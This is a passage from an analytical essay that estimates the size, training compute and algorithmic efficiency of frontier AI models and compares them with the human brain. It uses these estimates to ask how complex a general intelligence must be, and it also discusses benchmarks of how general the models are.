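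The environments are the best candidate for what Hanson had in mind. People, increasingly with AI's help, have to invent the tasks and decide what counts as success, and training in a coding environment may do little to improve a model's graphic design. If every field needs its own environments, progress depends on a lot of separate work, much as Hanson expected. There are signs of this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give training aimed at particular benchmarks as one reason AI does better on benchmarks than at real jobs. They compare it to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

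On the other hand, the program that learns from the environments doesn't need a new part for each one. The model acts, the environment returns a score, and the same procedure adjusts the parameters. The environments are more like a school curriculum than innate modules, and we don't count a person's textbooks as part of the genome. Hutter's point about AIXI and its teacher applies here too. A developer could hide a solution in an environment, so anyone who leaves the environments out of the program's length has to say what they contain.

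Developers can train a model without any of the environments for one field and measure how much worse it performs in that field. If it performs only slightly worse, the environments mostly train general skills. No developer has published this experiment on a leading model.

### How many parameters the models have

The developers of the leading models don't publish parameter counts either. Li estimates them from how many obscure facts each model can recall, using the 1,400 questions that showed that newer models store facts no more compactly than older ones. This gives a rough idea of a model's size because a model can't recall a fact that it has no room to store.

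Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity with the help of six "landmark" models, the smallest with half a billion parameters and the largest a leading commercial model. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Many of the hardest questions ask for the specialty of a little-known computer scientist and one piece of that person's work. Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models whose sizes are public:

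$$A=0.159\,\log_{10}N+0.242$$

Here A is the share of questions a model answers correctly, averaged over the seven levels, and N is its number of parameters in billions. The constant 0.242 follows from Li's published estimates. On this line, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores among the open models. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size.

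To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reverses the formula. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives

$$N=10^{(0.826-0.242)/0.159}\approx 4{,}700$$

or 4.7 trillion parameters. Because N is in the exponent's result, small changes in the score matter a great deal. Five more percentage points would double the estimate.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
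| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

Li's first version, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely online. Two readers re-ran the code and found a serious scoring error. That version deducted a point for a wrong answer but nothing for a refusal. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on hard questions should often have been negative. The paper said that negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the average score of the smallest models from about −0.39 to 0.05 and barely changed the scores of the large ones. The line relating scores to parameter counts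 therefore became too flat, so a high score translated into an enormous parameter count.

The critics also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Some asked about a researcher who shares a name with another researcher, and one listed a database expert's field as programming languages. After correcting both problems, the critics got 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5. They took the size of the change as evidence that the method can't give reliable figures for the largest models, and they didn't think 1.5 trillion was the true size.

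Li accepted much of this. The current version has no penalty for wrong answers and leaves out 89 defective questions.

| Scoring method | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| First version, with negative scores raised to zero | 9.7 trillion |
| Critics' version, with negative scores kept | 1.5 trillion |
| Current version, with no penalty | 4.7 trillion |

The critics did confirm the main pattern, that larger open models recall more obscure facts. But only a couple of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, so any estimate well above that size extends the line past nearly all of its data. Refusals can also lower the estimates. Li's estimates for the Claude Opus models without extended reasoning fall from 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 0.24 trillion for version 4.8. The later models more often decline to answer when unsure, and a refusal now counts the same as not knowing, so Li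 doesn't think the models shrank.

A second way to guess the number of parameters is from hardware, since a model has to fit in the memory of the machines that run it. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* uses this to suggest about 3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4 and 10 trillion for Claude Mythos, a larger Anthropic model. Both methods are crude, but both put the largest models between one and fifteen trillion parameters, or 2 to 30 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

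Most of these models probably use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Li found that a model's total number of parameters predicts its knowledge better than the number it uses for each token. The total also determines how long the model's description is, while the number used for each token determines how much computation the model needs to run.

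### Why facts inflate the count

Li divides a model's parameters into three groups:

$$N=N_{\text{fact}}+N_{\text{proc}}+N_{\text{ling}}$$

The first group stores facts, the second handles procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and the third handles language. Real networks don't divide their parameters this neatly, but the formula shows why total size is a poor guide to the size intelligence requires. Better training can shrink the second and third groups, but the first must stay large enough to hold the facts, at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

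People know far fewer facts. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from tests of how quickly people learn and forget, that an adult remembers about a billion bits over a lifetime. At 2 bits per parameter, 500 million parameters could hold this, about a ten-thousandth of Li's estimate for GPT-5.5. Landauer's figure may leave out much of what people know, such as how to walk or recognise a voice, but the true figure would have to be thousands of times higher to close the gap.

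Comparisons between models also suggest that recall differs from intelligence. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored higher on Li's questions than GPT-5.4, which is much better at reasoning. Part of GPT-4.1's lead comes from guessing, because it almost never answers "I don't know." Even so, a large gain in reasoning didn't require a larger store of obscure facts.

None of this shows how many parameters would remain if the unnecessary facts were removed. A model with trillions of parameters also holds dozens of languages, programming libraries and much else that is neither an obscure fact nor a general skill. The size of today's models therefore can't confirm or rule out Karpathy's guess of a billion parameters for a cognitive core.

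### How much computation training takes

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published figures on the computation used to train its Claude models. Kaplan wrote that most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement that many of them used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes training after pretraining. This contradicts outsiders' assumption that the strongest models take well over 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ in 2020, roughly a three-hundredth of 10²⁶.

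"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from hardware, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. For the Opus 4 series, Nesov now guesses about 450 billion parameters in use for each token, and 60 tokens of training text for each of those parameters. That makes 27 trillion tokens, and the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

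$$6\times(4.5\times10^{11})\times(2.7\times10^{13})\approx 7\times10^{25}$$

This is just under Anthropic's limit, as it should be, since Nesov revised the guess to fit the announcement.

The news matters for regulation because several laws and proposals apply strict rules starting at 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said such a threshold could miss capable models. The company now recommends 10²⁵. Such a threshold is based on the assumption that dangerous ability requires a minimum amount of computation, and that amount keeps falling.

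### How fast the requirements fall

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, although he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress in the usual way, as better software needing less computation to reach the same level of ability. Measuring this progress requires comparing models from different years on one scale, which is difficult because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models.

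Ho and colleagues built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They gave each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and chose the numbers that best reproduce the known scores through

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they took. With every model on one scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

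Other estimates vary widely. Alexander used a threefold yearly gain when he reviewed Cotra's forecast. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher number for how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones. A commenter objects that some of the earlier models, such as Grok 3, used a great deal of computation to make up for poor algorithms, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

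The choice of rate makes an enormous difference after only a few years. Suppose that some ability takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10²⁰ |

No such trend can continue forever, because every ability requires some minimum amount of computation. The trend doesn't show what that minimum is, but it shows that any particular model used much more than that.

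Researchers disagree about how much of the overall progress came from better algorithms. The computation used to train frontier systems grew about 5,000-fold over the period for which outsiders have good data, and this probably contributed more than algorithms did. Kaplan's claim may also be right, since it covers only recent years and he can see Anthropic's internal figures.

The kind of improvement matters more for the length of a learning program. Much of the gain up to 2023 seems to have come from two changes. The first was the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer, which replaced one short network definition with another. The second was training smaller models on more text with the same amount of computation, which only requires changing settings. Neither change suggests that progress comes from accumulating detail, though later improvements, which are mostly secret, might.

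The number of parameters needed for a given skill is falling too. Li measured how much open models of a fixed size improved each month on several tests.

| Test | Content | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 2.0 percentage points |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.8 |
| MMLU | an easier version of the same | 0.6 |
| Li's questions | obscure facts | 0.1 |
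| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.03 |

At a fixed model size, scores rise faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, they rise about 24 points in a year.

The headline rate, a halving of the necessary size every three and a half months, is harder to believe over long periods. Over three years it gives about ten halvings, so a model with 56 million parameters should now match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Li notes that models with 135 million parameters still score close to chance on the standard tests. In Li's example, 7 billion parameters match 70 billion after three years, which implies a halving about every eleven months. The rate could be faster, since models smaller than 7 billion parameters may also match the old one. Even at the slower rate, the best current models are much larger than their skills require.

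### Comparison with the brain

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* contains the best-known estimate of the brain's computation. Its main method counts signals at synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds on average, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these gives

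$$10^{13}\ \text{to}\ 10^{17}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and Cotra's forecast uses the same figure. The true number could be higher if important computation happens inside neurons, or lower if much of the signalling is redundant.

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs 10²² to 10²⁶ operations by the age of thirty, with 10²⁴ as a middle estimate. The next table compares this with a model like those in the Opus 4 series, using Nesov's guesses and a writing speed of 50 tokens per second.

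| Measure | Human | Large model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | about 10¹⁴ synapses | a few trillion parameters |
| Computation to learn | 10²² to 10²⁶ operations by age thirty | just under 10²⁶ operations |
| Computation to run | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second | about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second |
| Language received | at most 150 megabytes by age ten | about 54 terabytes |

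The model took about a hundred times as much computation to train as the middle estimate for a brain, but it has far fewer adjustable numbers than a brain and may take less computation to run. The difference in language is much larger, with the model taking in about 360,000 times as much as a person. If the broad models are less efficient than people, it is mainly in how much text they need.

The comparison leaves out the evolution that produced the human brain. It also leaves out failed experiments and earlier AI models, including some models that generated or filtered the training data. But it undercuts one argument for a high minimum complexity, that machines could reach broad abilities only with vastly more computation than a brain uses.

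### How general the models are

The evidence on whether these models are generally intelligent is mixed. The strongest results are in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The same month, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, as Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

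Nobody had written these proofs before, which partly answers the objection that language models only absorb what people have written. The proofs still build on human mathematics. After OpenAI proved in October that quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions, a committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said that it hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind it. Mathematics also shares some of the features that made Go suitable for self-play. A computer can check a proof without human help, so a model can practise as much as its developer can afford. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do work that nobody can score automatically.

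The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

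Fable 5.2 fails nearly 60% of the projects in the index, but a typical person would also fail most of them. Each project was originally the work of a specialist in its field, and hardly anyone could animate a video, design a building and program a game to a professional standard. By this measure Fable 5.2 is broader than any individual, though much less reliable than the right specialist.

The research group Epoch AI compared models with its own staff. The tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects, require a model to gather the relevant background and use several tools. In the first round, Hong and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. For the second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in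 that round met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results but differ by 17 points on these tasks, so the benchmarks don't measure everything that matters at work.

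Abilities also vary by field. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 points in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). These differences are small, and people's talents are uneven too. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence with deep gaps (reported by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

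The most important gap may be in learning, which is part of general intelligence. A model can pick up a new task from instructions and examples within a single session, but its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can keep notes for later sessions, but these are a poor substitute for the months of practice in which a new employee can learn from mistakes.

These models aren't generally intelligent if the definition allows no gaps in ability. If strengths can offset weaknesses, Fable 5.2 has a reasonable claim to general intelligence, and the best argument against that claim is how little the model learns from experience.

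### Which upper bounds would follow

If Fable 5.2 counts as generally intelligent, it gives an upper bound on each measure. The trained system needs no more storage than the model's parameters, probably less than 30 terabytes, plus the software around the model. Training probably takes at most a few times 10²⁶ operations, not counting earlier models that supplied data. These figures would apply to an ordinary computer running at a practical speed. The genome can't provide such a bound, because its 100 megabytes of useful information work only inside a cell or in an impossibly slow simulation of one.

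The length of the learning program is harder to bound because Anthropic's code is secret. At forty characters a line, two million lines take up 80 megabytes, about the same as the useful part of the genome. Google's old translation system had a quarter as many lines for a single task. Unless the code for training Fable 5.2 has more than about two million lines, it would be a learning program no longer than a person's. The program would still need tens of terabytes of human text and a large set of practice environments, and counting those as part of the program would give a far higher figure.

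If Fable 5.2 doesn't count as a general intelligence, none of these numbers is an upper or a lower bound on the complexity of one. How AI systems are closing the gap to general intelligence still gives some weaker evidence. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. If that rise came from larger networks and better general training, the learning program hardly had to grow. If it came from thousands of new environments, each built for one kind of project, Hanson's view looks more likely. Anthropic hasn't published enough about how it trained Fable 5.2 for outsiders to tell which it was.
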